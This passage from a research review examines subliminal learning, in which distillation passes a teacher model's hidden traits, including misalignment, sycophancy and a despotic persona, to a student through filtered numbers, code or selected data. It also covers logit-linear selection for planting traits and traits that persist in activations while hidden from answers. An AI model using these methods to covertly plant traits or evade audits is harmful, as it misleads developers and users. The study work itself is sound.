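*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, in rare cases, sideways, but never away.

Suppose that fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by adding a small amount to each of the base model's weights. Let T be the list of these amounts. The student still has the base model's weights. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output on the training inputs changes as each weight increases, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Because T is small, the teacher's outputs on the training inputs differ from the student's by about JT.

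The student now takes one training step to reduce half the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

S = η Jᵀ J T

Here η is the step size, a small positive number that the developer chooses. Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, and it converts a gap in outputs back into changes of weights. To see whether S points towards the teacher, multiply each entry of S by the matching entry of T and add up the products. This sum is the dot product:

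T · S = η |JT|²

The term |JT|² is the sum of the squared gaps in output, so it can't be negative, whatever the training inputs are. It is zero only if the teacher and student give the same outputs on those inputs, which leaves the student nothing to learn. Language models train on probabilities instead of squared gaps, but the argument still works. If J describes the scores that go into the softmax, the variance of the teacher's changes in score, weighted by each token's probability, replaces |JT|² and also can't be negative.

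The inputs do affect the size of the step towards the teacher. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a hidden preference for cats and trained copies of the original model on its answers to three kinds of prompt. The copies named the cat as their favourite animal 91% of the time after training on random numbers, 63% after gibberish and 34% after medical questions, compared with about 3% without the biased data. A state that distils only answers on a narrow technical subject may therefore inherit less of the teacher's trait than one that distils a broad mixture, though 34% is still a large effect.

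### A worked example with two students

Suppose a model has only two weights, w, and its output on an input x is w·x, the first weight times the first number plus the second weight times the second. The base model has weights (1, 1) and the teacher has (1.3, 1.4), so the difference T is (0.3, 0.4). The trait in this example is the output on the input (0, 1), which rose from 1 in the base model to 1.4 in the teacher.

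The shared-base student trains only on the input (1, 1), not on the trait input. Its output on (1, 1) is 2 and the teacher's is 2.7, a gap of 0.7. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.7 × (1, 1) = (0.07, 0.07), which raises its trait output to 1.07. The dot product is 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.049, which matches the formula's value of 0.1 × 0.7².

Another student comes from a different base. Its weights are also (1, 1), but it represents the same training input as (1, −1) and the trait input as (0, 1). Its output on the training input is 0, so a step toward the teacher's 2.7 changes its weights by 0.1 × 2.7 × (1, −1) = (0.27, −0.27). Its trait output then falls from 1 to 0.73, moving away from the teacher's trait even as its output on the training input moves closer to the teacher's.

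Most of that fall would have happened without the trait. If the teacher had been the unaltered base model, with an output of 2, the different-base student would have moved by (0.2, −0.2) and ended with a trait output of 0.80. The teacher's trait therefore lowered the result by 0.07. The shared-base student would not have moved under the unaltered teacher, so the trait raised its result by 0.07.

The minus sign comes from how the different-base student happens to represent its input. If it represented the training input as (−1, 1), its trait output would be 1.27 with the altered teacher and 1.20 with the unaltered one, a rise of 0.07. So the theorem guarantees nothing when the bases differ. The traits a model picks up on the own-base route need not shift in the same direction as the teacher's, but that doesn't show that a state taking this route is safe.

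### Many steps

The theorem covers only one training step, while real distillation takes thousands. For linear models like the one above, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student trained to convergence closes only the part of the gap to its teacher that lies in the directions its data cover. The shared-base student would end at (1.35, 1.35). Its trait output would be 1.35, most of the way to the teacher's 1.4, after training on a single input that isn't the trait input.

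In a real network J changes as the weights change, so the guarantee holds only for the first step. Kitkana and Arora measured what happens over later steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. They trained the teacher on the digits alone. The student began from the teacher's starting weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit in training, but it recognised 55% of them on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

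The student's steps improved its digit reading 78% of the time, but only slightly. The average cosine between the direction of training and the direction that would best improve digit reading was 0.0075, an angle of 89.6 degrees. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small component that helped digit reading from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. An effect that was almost undetectable at any one step had added up over about 300 steps. The experiment shows cause and effect unusually clearly, though in a network tens of thousands of times smaller than a national language model.

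Li and colleagues explain this by splitting each step into three parts: one that can't point away from what the teacher learned, one that comes from the drift in J, and one that comes from the teacher's training on other examples. The last two can be larger than the first at any moment. Li and colleagues treat them as noise that averages to zero over many steps. This fits their measurements, but it is an assumption in the derivation.

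The theorem also requires T to be small. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that as they trained a teacher further from the shared start, the student learned more from it at first and then less, because JT no longer approximated the gap well. A commercial teacher may have had months of training after it left its base model, so it could be well outside the range where the theorem is reliable.

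Most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. This can also break the guarantee, but it does not seem to matter much in practice. Kitkana and Arora used Adam, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer with plain gradient descent as well.

### Sampled text

The theorem assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs, which hard distillation does not provide. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* describes transfer as expected under soft distillation but harder to explain under hard distillation. It attributes most of the effect to divergence tokens, the few tokens that a teacher with a different trait would not have written.

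Part of the answer is that sampling preserves the direction of training on average. In the earlier example, the teacher writes "seven" 33% of the time and the student 30%. When the teacher writes "seven", training pushes the student's score for that token up by 0.70 units. When it writes something else, training pushes the score down by 0.30. About two-thirds of the answers therefore push the student the wrong way, but the average push is 0.33 × 0.70 − 0.67 × 0.30 = 0.03, the same as if the student had trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

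This works only if the training text is a fair sample of what the teacher would write. Hu and colleagues point out that it often isn't, because developers may lower the temperature, restrict sampling to the most likely tokens or filter the answers afterwards. At a temperature of zero, the teacher always writes its most likely token. If that token is "eight" with or without the trait, the difference between 33% and 30% doesn't affect the text at that point. The trait can then change the text only where two tokens are so close in probability that it changes which one is more likely.

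### Moving towards the teacher and acquiring the trait

A student can move towards its teacher and still show less of the trait. In the two-weight example, if the shared-base student trains on (2, −1) instead of (1, 1), its output is 1 and the teacher's is 1.2, so its weights move by (0.04, −0.02). The dot product of this step with T is 0.004, which is positive, as the theorem requires, but the trait output falls to 0.98.

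This happens because the teacher's first weight also changed, in a way unrelated to the trait. If only the second weight had changed, so that T was (0, 0.4), the same training input would have moved the student by (−0.08, 0.04) and raised its trait output to 1.04. The theorem therefore extends to the trait itself when the teacher differs from the base model only by one small training step on that trait. Laboratory teachers can come close to this, because researchers often make them by adding one preference to a base model. A commercial teacher's weights reflect thousands of other changes, any of which might outweigh the trait's effect on what the student learns.

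The student may also copy outputs that do not show the trait. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained a teacher further so that it confused trousers with sandals. The student started from the same clean network and copied only the teacher's answers about digits. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the confusion did not pass on. In a simpler and very narrow network, the student confused the two items about 41% as often as its teacher, and transfer declined as Zhang and Chen made the network wider. They attribute the difference between the two designs to the share of the relevant weight change that affects the digit outputs, which they estimate at roughly zero in the convolutional networks and 11% in the narrow one. A shared base therefore does not guarantee inheritance, and a larger network may keep its subjects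 separate enough to block some of it.

### How much teacher and student must share

Li and colleagues conclude from their digit experiments that shared starting weights are strictly necessary. Their student reached 75% accuracy when it had the same starting weights as the teacher, but 10%, no better than guessing, when its starting weights were different.

Brockers and colleagues found that this claim is too strong. They randomised the student's weights one layer at a time. With fresh weights in both hidden layers, the student still learned to read digits from noise, though less efficiently, if it had enough spare outputs to copy. It even learned when its architecture differed from the teacher's. But it needed a compatible output head, the final layer that converts the network's internal representation into outputs. With fresh weights in the head for digits, the student always did no better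 than guessing. The two results are consistent if Li and colleagues' different start included different output heads.

Language models from different developers have separately trained output layers, which Brockers and colleagues' result suggests would hinder transfer. But these models learn from much the same internet text, which could make their representations partly compatible. Tang and colleagues tested whether small Pythia models, which researchers built to study pre-training, could pass on a preference for an animal through numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two models had the same initial random weights but saw their pre-training data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When both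 the weights and the order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points. So models with different initial weights can pass on a preference, but the effect in this test was usually tiny.

### The log-linearity account

The theorem also leaves out a common kind of teacher, one that gets its trait from a system prompt. This is a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation, such as an order to love owls. The prompt changes none of the model's weights, so T is zero and the formula predicts no transfer. Aden-Ali and colleagues address prompted teachers directly.

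They write s for the system prompt, p for the user's question and r for the whole response. Their hypothesis is that each system prompt has a vector φ(s), and each pair of question and response a vector ψ(p, r), such that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

A vector here is a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers. That is few compared with the variety of possible instructions and responses, so the hypothesis is a strong one. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proposed it in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They tabulated the scores that modern models give to many responses after many prompts, and found that a comparatively small number of underlying patterns reproduced most of each table. They could also generate a sensible response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

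If the hypothesis holds, an instruction to love owls amounts to a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(no instruction). Any training example then has a score, the amount by which the instruction makes the response more probable:

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ v · ψ(p, r)

A response that praises owls has a high score, while a list of numbers has a score very slightly above or below zero. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the account, adds the assumption that fine-tuning leaves the vectors ψ roughly where they are and shifts the model's default position, φ(no instruction), in the direction of the sum of the training examples' vectors. If that sum points along v, the student comes to act as though someone had told it to love owls.

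Many very weak scores can produce a large sum. Suppose 10,000 examples are vectors of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, pointing in random directions except that each leans towards v by 0.01. No single example looks suspicious, because a random vector would typically lean about that far. But the leanings along v all have the same sign, so they add up to 100, while those along any other given direction mostly cancel, leaving about 1.

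Responses that a teacher writes under an instruction lean this way automatically. Their average score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities with and without the instruction, which is never negative. Hu and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited unfiltered data, no other system prompt fits the teacher's responses as well as the one that produced them.

### Hidden traits from selection alone

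The account also implies that the teacher need not write anything. A dataset that nobody designed to teach a trait still contains examples that lean slightly towards it, and someone could simply pick those out. Aden-Ali and colleagues call their way of doing this logit-linear selection. It uses a preference dataset, in which each question comes with a better response, r⁺, and a worse one, r⁻. The selecting model calculates how far the instruction widens the gap between them:

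Δ = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

In the experiments that Shetty (2026) describes in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, the researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to select examples from Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. They kept the highest-scoring tenth, removed any examples directly related to the trait, and trained students on the rest with no system prompt. In one case the instruction was to bring up a favourite animal in everything, and a student answered a question about household budgets with a warning about "the elephant in the bushes". Students also replied in a foreign language after training only on English examples, and took on the persona of a despotic ruler.

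This matters for states that use a foreign model only as a judge, because its choices can in principle pass on a trait that none of the chosen answers mentions. But the experiment selects for a trait much more strongly than ordinary judging does, because its selection score measures only that one known trait. A judge that scores answers on quality would favour its own trait only incidentally, so the selected data would be less biased towards it.

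### What the account predicts for other architectures

The formula doesn't refer to weights, so it doesn't require a shared base. If two models have similar vectors ψ for the same questions and responses, examples that lean towards a trait in one model lean towards it in the other, whatever their architectures. Syla and Li explicitly assume that ψ is approximately universal across models in this way. The assumption has some independent support, since Golowich and colleagues found that the linear relations among a model's outputs are consistent across language models. According to the abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selected examples worked on students with different architectures.

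The theorem in Shetty's slides covers fewer cases than the prediction, because it assumes that the selecting model is close to the student's starting model. Under that assumption and some milder ones, the trained student's preferences between responses correlate with those the starting model would have had under the instruction. If the student comes from another model family, the argument depends on how similar the two models' vectors are, which has to be measured for each pair.

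Some evidence also suggests that part of the signal is specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that random noise in the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as large in Gemma and 1.8 times as large in Llama. A theory based on what models have in common does not obviously explain this increase. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. It found that images chosen by a biased model shifted the preferences of students with the same starting weights as that model. None of the four tests on students with different starting weights met the paper's criterion for transfer.

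If the log-linearity account is right, the choice of training text matters for a state on the own-base route. Lists of numbers may be linked to a trait only through the quirks of one model, whereas two separately trained models are far more likely to represent a piece of ordinary prose in the same way. The broad everyday answers that make distillation useful would therefore also be the most likely to carry a trait between model families.

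## Experiments in which teacher and student share a base model

According to the theorem for a shared base, a student's weights should drift towards its teacher's almost regardless of the text it trains on. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who proved the theorem, also ran the first experiments on language models, which are the laboratory counterpart of the same-family route. They released a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Many researchers have since repeated the design, which is cheap to run, but they still disagree about why it works.

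### The number-sequence experiment

The experimenters take two copies of one model. They turn one copy into the teacher by giving it a system prompt, such as an instruction to love owls. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The other copy, the student, trains on the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt. They then ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

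Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23% to 38% of the replies, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. When teacher and student were both GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. Both students trained on numbers from the same model, so the gap must come from the instruction given to the first teacher.

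Cloud and colleagues also passed the trait on through computer code and reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. These are closer to what a state would want from a foreign model than lists of numbers are. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, later found transfer in Qwen2.5-7B with Python code and with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after filtering out explicit mentions of the trait.

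For the misaligned teacher, the filter also had to catch numbers with bad associations. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) followed the same approach and banned 666, 911, 187, 13, 420 and 69. Cloud and colleagues' student still gave harmful answers, and Hughes took the headline of a news report, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from one of them.

Results with open-weight models are less consistent. In Cloud and colleagues' repeats, Qwen2.5-7B passed on preferences for only some of the animals, although the effect was more consistent under a more sensitive test. Results for Llama conflict. Hu and colleagues saw very little change in two Llama-3 students, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found no effect in Llama 3.1. But in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. That experiment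 used 30,000 lists instead of 10,000 and tuned the training settings for each model, which may explain the difference. A failed transfer in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the effect does not occur in that model.

Cloud and colleagues found that lists of numbers seldom carry a trait between different models. Vo and colleagues say transfer requires a shared base or matched behaviour. Two models of the same brand may have neither. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, the student outscored every control student in only 18% of runs, and the median rise in those runs was 1.9 percentage points. Both figures are far below those for identical models.

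### A digit reader trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues also designed the digit experiment that Kitkana and Arora later repeated. A student that shares the teacher's starting weights is trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, yet it learns to read digits. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across Kitkana and Arora's 100 runs, which differed only in their random numbers, so the amount of transfer can vary almost threefold by chance.

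Noise contains no meaning that a filter could detect, so faint hints in the wording of the data cannot explain the effect in this experiment. Noise also teaches the student better than real images do. Li and colleagues attribute this to real images varying in only a few ways, so that copying the teacher's outputs on them draws on a small part of what the network has learned, while copying its outputs on noise draws on all of it. Adding spare outputs also helps, because each gives the student another measurement of the teacher's internal state.

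Even here, teacher and student may not need the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning*, a research summary from the DAIR.AI Academy, reports that the *Nature* version adds digit experiments in which the ability passed between networks with different starting weights. This agrees with Brockers and colleagues' results on students with newly initialized hidden layers.

### Which tokens carry the trait

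Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an early explanation called token entanglement. A language model's last layer holds a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and because there are many more tokens than dimensions, some vectors must overlap. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also slightly raises that of an unrelated token such as "087". If this account is right, a teacher that prefers owls writes "087" a little too often, training raises the student's probability for "087", and the overlap raises its probability for "owl" too.

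Zur and colleagues tested the link without any training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on numbers worked for 7. For most animals, the linked numbers were also unusually common in the matching teacher's lists. But entanglement through rare tokens could not explain the whole effect, because the success rate for owls fell only from 60% to about 28% when they stopped GPT-4.1 nano from writing any token with a probability below 5%.

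The prompting result shows that the model connects a number with an animal, but not that training uses this connection. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that "entanglement" can mean at least four things. For example, the output probabilities of the animal and the number may rise and fall together, or their vectors in the last layer may point in similar directions. Evidence for one kind of entanglement does not establish the others.

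*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* tested the explanation more strictly and found that transfer required neither entangled numbers nor random sampling. One test removed the entangled numbers from the lists, which should have weakened transfer if those numbers carried the trait. Another had the teacher always write its most likely token, which should have weakened transfer if the student needed many random draws to reconstruct the teacher's probabilities.

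The researchers traced the trait to divergence tokens instead. To find them, they took a list written by a teacher told to love owls and worked out, token by token, what the same model would have written if told to love another animal. The tokens differed at roughly 5% to 18% of positions. Students trained only on these divergence tokens still acquired the trait, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

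This fits the theory of sampled text, because teachers with different traits diverge at a temperature of zero where two tokens are nearly tied. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always chose its most likely token, but a preference for eagles passed on better at higher temperatures.

Other experiments also suggest that a few tokens play a large role. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compared several ways of finding the parts of the data responsible for the trait, and filtering by divergence tokens worked best for most animals and models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more or less likely the trait made each token. The five most affected tokens in a list accounted for 67% of the total difference for a preference for owls, and 71% for a tendency to give malicious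 responses. But finding divergence tokens requires comparing teachers with rival traits, so a state would have to know roughly what kind of trait it was looking for.

Entanglement seems to matter more in soft distillation, where the student sees the teacher's probabilities. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), the trait was a raised probability for one word, such as "seven". The researchers hid that word from the training signal, but the student still learned to favour it. When they also hid the 5, 20 and then 100 tokens most entangled with the word, a measure of this leak fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03. Hiding the same number of equally common random tokens left it at 0.49. These figures come from a single run, but the steady decline is hard to explain without entanglement.

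The form of the signal that carries a trait may also depend on the model, so a finding from one model may not hold for another. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The new lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with about a billion. When earlier researchers ran similar tests on instruction-tuned models, most of the effect disappeared.

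### What changes inside the student

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, but not how training on a few odd digits produces a love of cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an answer. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of several thousand numbers, the model's activations. Adding one fixed vector to the activations, known as a steering vector, can push the model towards a subject or a tone. Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the instruction causes in the teacher and the shift that training causes in the student:

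v_teacher = mean of [ h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

v_student = mean of [ h_student(neutral instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

Here h is the original model's activations, h_student is the trained student's, and the mean is taken over many number prompts x. The student's shift pointed in a similar direction to v_teacher. When the student had trained on unbiased numbers instead, the cosine between the two vectors was only about 0.1.

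Blank and colleagues then removed v_teacher from a teacher that still had its instruction, and the numbers it generated passed on almost none of the trait. When they added v_teacher to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers passed on the trait. Adding v_student to the original model made it favour the animal, and cancelling v_student in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. They found similar results with code, with paraphrased text and with a teacher that had acquired its preference through fine-tuning.

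The account also helps to explain why some traits fail to transfer. Students mostly learned preferences for the animals whose vectors could directly change the original model's preferences, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals. Students also learned random vectors, but these produced no recognisable trait. Different models represent the same animal by different vectors, which would explain why lists of numbers rarely transfer traits between them. In one test, steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that a biased Qwen had written.

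*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* disputes the generality of this account. In its experiments, students of steered teachers acquired a steering vector, but students of teachers with a system prompt did not, even though they learned the preference at least as well. The conflict may come partly from measurement, because the researchers compared the students with a vector extracted from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues extracted theirs from the instruction that had biased the teacher. But this difference does not explain why training a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers also failed.

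Zhao and Zhong compared the two kinds of explanation, steering and token entanglement, on the same data. They gave Qwen teachers each of 30 traits in turn and measured how much the student's probability of giving each of 30 answers rose, for 900 trait-answer pairs. Across 12 settings, the effect of steering the original model with the teacher's vector correlated with the actual transfer at between 0.35 and 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for a measure of entangled tokens. Steering therefore predicts much better than entanglement which preferences will rise, though it leaves part of the effect unexplained.

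Several experiments trace the transferred trait to changes in the model's early layers. According to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuning a single early layer can be enough for the trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* narrows the location further, largely to the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt that identifies the model as Qwen. The researchers could switch the student's newly trained weights on or off at each word. Most of the preference remained when the new weights were active only at "Qwen", but very little remained when they were active everywhere except at that word.

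The student's new preference depended on part of the prompt. At LoRA rank 32, students trained under Qwen's default prompt named the wolf 50% of the time when tested under the same prompt, but only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The word "Qwen" is not essential, since students trained and tested under a prompt naming ChatGPT reached 98% at rank 8. A government that gives its model a new name and system prompt might therefore suppress an inherited preference without removing it.

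Vo and colleagues found direct evidence that a trait can remain in a student's activations when its answers don't show it. With an empty system prompt, their Qwen students stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted toward those of the owl-loving teacher on every test question. When the researchers added a student's shift to the original model's activations, the original model began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

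### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Researchers usually train the student with LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* varied the LoRA rank, and with it the number of trained weights. Transfer rose with rank and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models, but they interpret this as part of the mechanism rather than as a sign that the effect is an artefact. If full fine-tuning always blocked transfer, a well-funded state could protect its model by training every weight.

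The comparison used one learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank. This was a weakness because low ranks need larger steps. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall at the shared rate, then shows that the pattern disappears when each rank has its own best rate. Trait transfer is then strongest at the lowest ranks and declines steadily as rank increases.

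Students trained at high ranks or by full fine-tuning need more distinct examples to acquire a trait. With 10,000 lists, students trained at rank 256 or by full fine-tuning do not pick up a preference for cats at any learning rate. With 250,000 lists, students at every rank acquire the traits, and full fine-tuning approaches the same level as the number of lists grows towards a million. Repeating lists helps less than adding new ones, and 40 passes through 10,000 lists have less effect than two passes through 25,800. This makes sense if divergence tokens carry the trait, because each token is compatible with many possible preferences, and a student needs many different ones before only the teacher's preference fits them all.

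Tang and colleagues provide separate evidence against the strong form of the LoRA claim, having observed transfer in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues had concluded that transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, and they could not reproduce another group's success without one. Tang and colleagues found that plain gradient descent works, but only at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. The effect of LoRA rank also varies. When students learn from preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, they can pick up more of the trait at higher ranks instead of less.

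The effect also occurs without LoRA, although LoRA produces it with far less data. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes GPT-4.1, so the method behind the strongest early result is unknown. For a state, the evidence suggests that full fine-tuning on ten thousand answers carries less risk than on a million. But these thresholds come from experiments with lists of numbers and simple preferences, and they could be quite different for prose or code.

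Soft distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's full token probabilities, can reduce the amount of text needed to transmit a trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem of reconstructing the teacher's steering vector from samples of text. Each sampled token gives little information about the probabilities it was drawn from. When Tang and colleagues gave students the full probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. Some of that signal was explicit, because the probabilities included those for the animal's own name. Dropping animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model. Soft distillation from an open-weight teacher would therefore make a state's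 training more efficient, but could also transmit the teacher's traits from much less text.

### Beyond favourite animals

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a less obvious trait than a favourite animal, namely whether a student picks up its teacher's habit of favouring one letter in multiple-choice questions. The student did so in 7 of 8 models, with shifts ranging from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, which was within the noise. The preference was located in late layers, whereas early layers matter for animal preferences. Phi-3-medium had a clear internal representation of the preference, but it had no effect on the letters the model chose, much like the hidden owl preference in Vo and colleagues' students.

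The evidence that sycophancy transfers is weaker. Vir and Bhatnagar trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on lists of numbers from a sycophantic teacher, and reported that about 250 lists were enough to raise its rate of sycophantic answers to 94%. They judged the answers with a small program that scores how similar two sentences are. Such a program could easily confuse agreeing with a false statement and correcting it, because the two can use almost the same words. The sudden jump is also not strong evidence of a sudden change inside the model, because a trait can grow smoothly in the model's output probabilities long before it shows up in sampled answers.

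A teacher's preference can also become a related preference in the student. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher told to love the colour emerald could raise the student's probability for "green" more than for "emerald". They tested 30 traits in each of several categories, including cities, which they grouped by region. In 75% of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% a trait from the same group did. The teacher's trait still came first in about a quarter of the tests, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. An inspector who suspects that a foreign model favours one company would therefore do well to ask the student about that company's whole industry and home country.

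In some cases the student picks up the subject but not the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers told to love or hate something. When the teacher hated cats, students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as when the teacher loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model did (8%). Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. A teacher's hostility towards a country might therefore make a student more likely to mention that country, and this trait could be hard to trace back to its source.

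In the same experiments, Amjith and colleagues found that the effect extended to images. They used Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and pictures, and trained each student only on lists of numbers. Of the 56 students, 53 came to represent unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was 0.8% of the distance between the two kinds of picture after 10,000 lists, and 5.4% after 100,000. The researchers then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a student trained by a cat-loving teacher, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. For colours and artistic styles, the increase was at most 0.8 points. A trait learned from text can therefore spread to another function of the same model, though not every trait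 does so visibly.

Traits can also survive a chain of distillations. Vo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred owls, used that student to teach another fresh copy, and continued for ten generations. The share of answers to animal questions that mentioned an owl fell from 100% in the teacher to 56% in the first student and 21% in the tenth. The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. These rates are probably higher than a typical chain would show, because the researchers chose two of their three starting teachers for producing lists that passed the filter. The result still matters to a state that trains on a public data set, because the model that generated the data may itself have been trained on another model's output.

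### From one teacher to a mixed training set

A national model's training differs from that of these students in ways that could weaken a trait. In the typical experiment, one teacher writes every training example under one instruction, so the small biases in the examples add up. A national developer combines answers from several models with human writing and local documents, whose biases may differ. Even when two teachers share a preference, combining their examples usually suppresses transfer if the teachers come from different model families, as the tests of cleaning methods show.

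These experiments do not show that a small share of foreign answers is safe. Most of them increase the number of examples while one teacher supplies them all, so they cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the share. MiniMax allegedly collected 13 million answers from Claude. If a national developer collected that many from a model with the same base as its own, they could make up a small part of its training text and still far outnumber the million lists that were enough to pass on a trait through full fine-tuning in the laboratory.

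In laboratory experiments, the teacher is also unusually similar to the student. It is usually the same model with an added instruction, whereas a developer's finished assistant differs more from its base model. The instruction is also extreme, often telling the teacher to think about one animal all the time. Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues consider such traits simplistic and call for research on more complex ones.

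Experimenters usually test the student right after it trains on the teacher's answers, but a government would probably train its model further on local material, replace the system prompt and adjust the model's behaviour before releasing it. Each of these steps could weaken an inherited trait or just hide it. A more realistic experiment would keep the number of biased answers fixed, add increasing amounts of ordinary text and other developers' answers, and test each student under a new system prompt before and after further training.

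## Experiments in which teacher and student come from different families

The theorem assumes that teacher and student share a base model, so it does not cover a state that pre-trains its own. The log-linearity account predicts that ordinary prose could still pass on a foreign teacher's traits. The experiments fit this prediction, since students trained on numbers from another family's teacher pick up its trait weakly or not at all, while students trained on its everyday answers can pick it up strongly.

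### Lists of numbers

Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers generated by Qwen teachers. Each teacher had a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. In four of the six pairings, the student named the teacher's animal less often than the untrained model did. The largest increase in any pairing was 1.3 percentage points.

A small effect appears with far more data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama-3.1-8B student was trained on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. It named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80%.

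Tang and colleagues could detect still smaller effects because they measured the probability that a student assigns to the animal's name. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the student assigned the name a higher probability than every control student did in 14% of runs, more than three times as often as chance would plausibly produce. In those runs, the probability rose by a median of 2.5 percentage points.

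Shared pre-training text may matter as much as shared weights. An OLMo student with the same pre-training corpus as its teacher but different starting weights exceeded every control in 48% of runs, compared with 37% for a student with the same starting weights but a different corpus. A national model pre-trained on the same public web text as its teacher might therefore be a little more receptive to the teacher's hidden traits than we would expect from its separate weights, although the typical rise was only 2 to 3 points in either case.

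### Phantom Transfer

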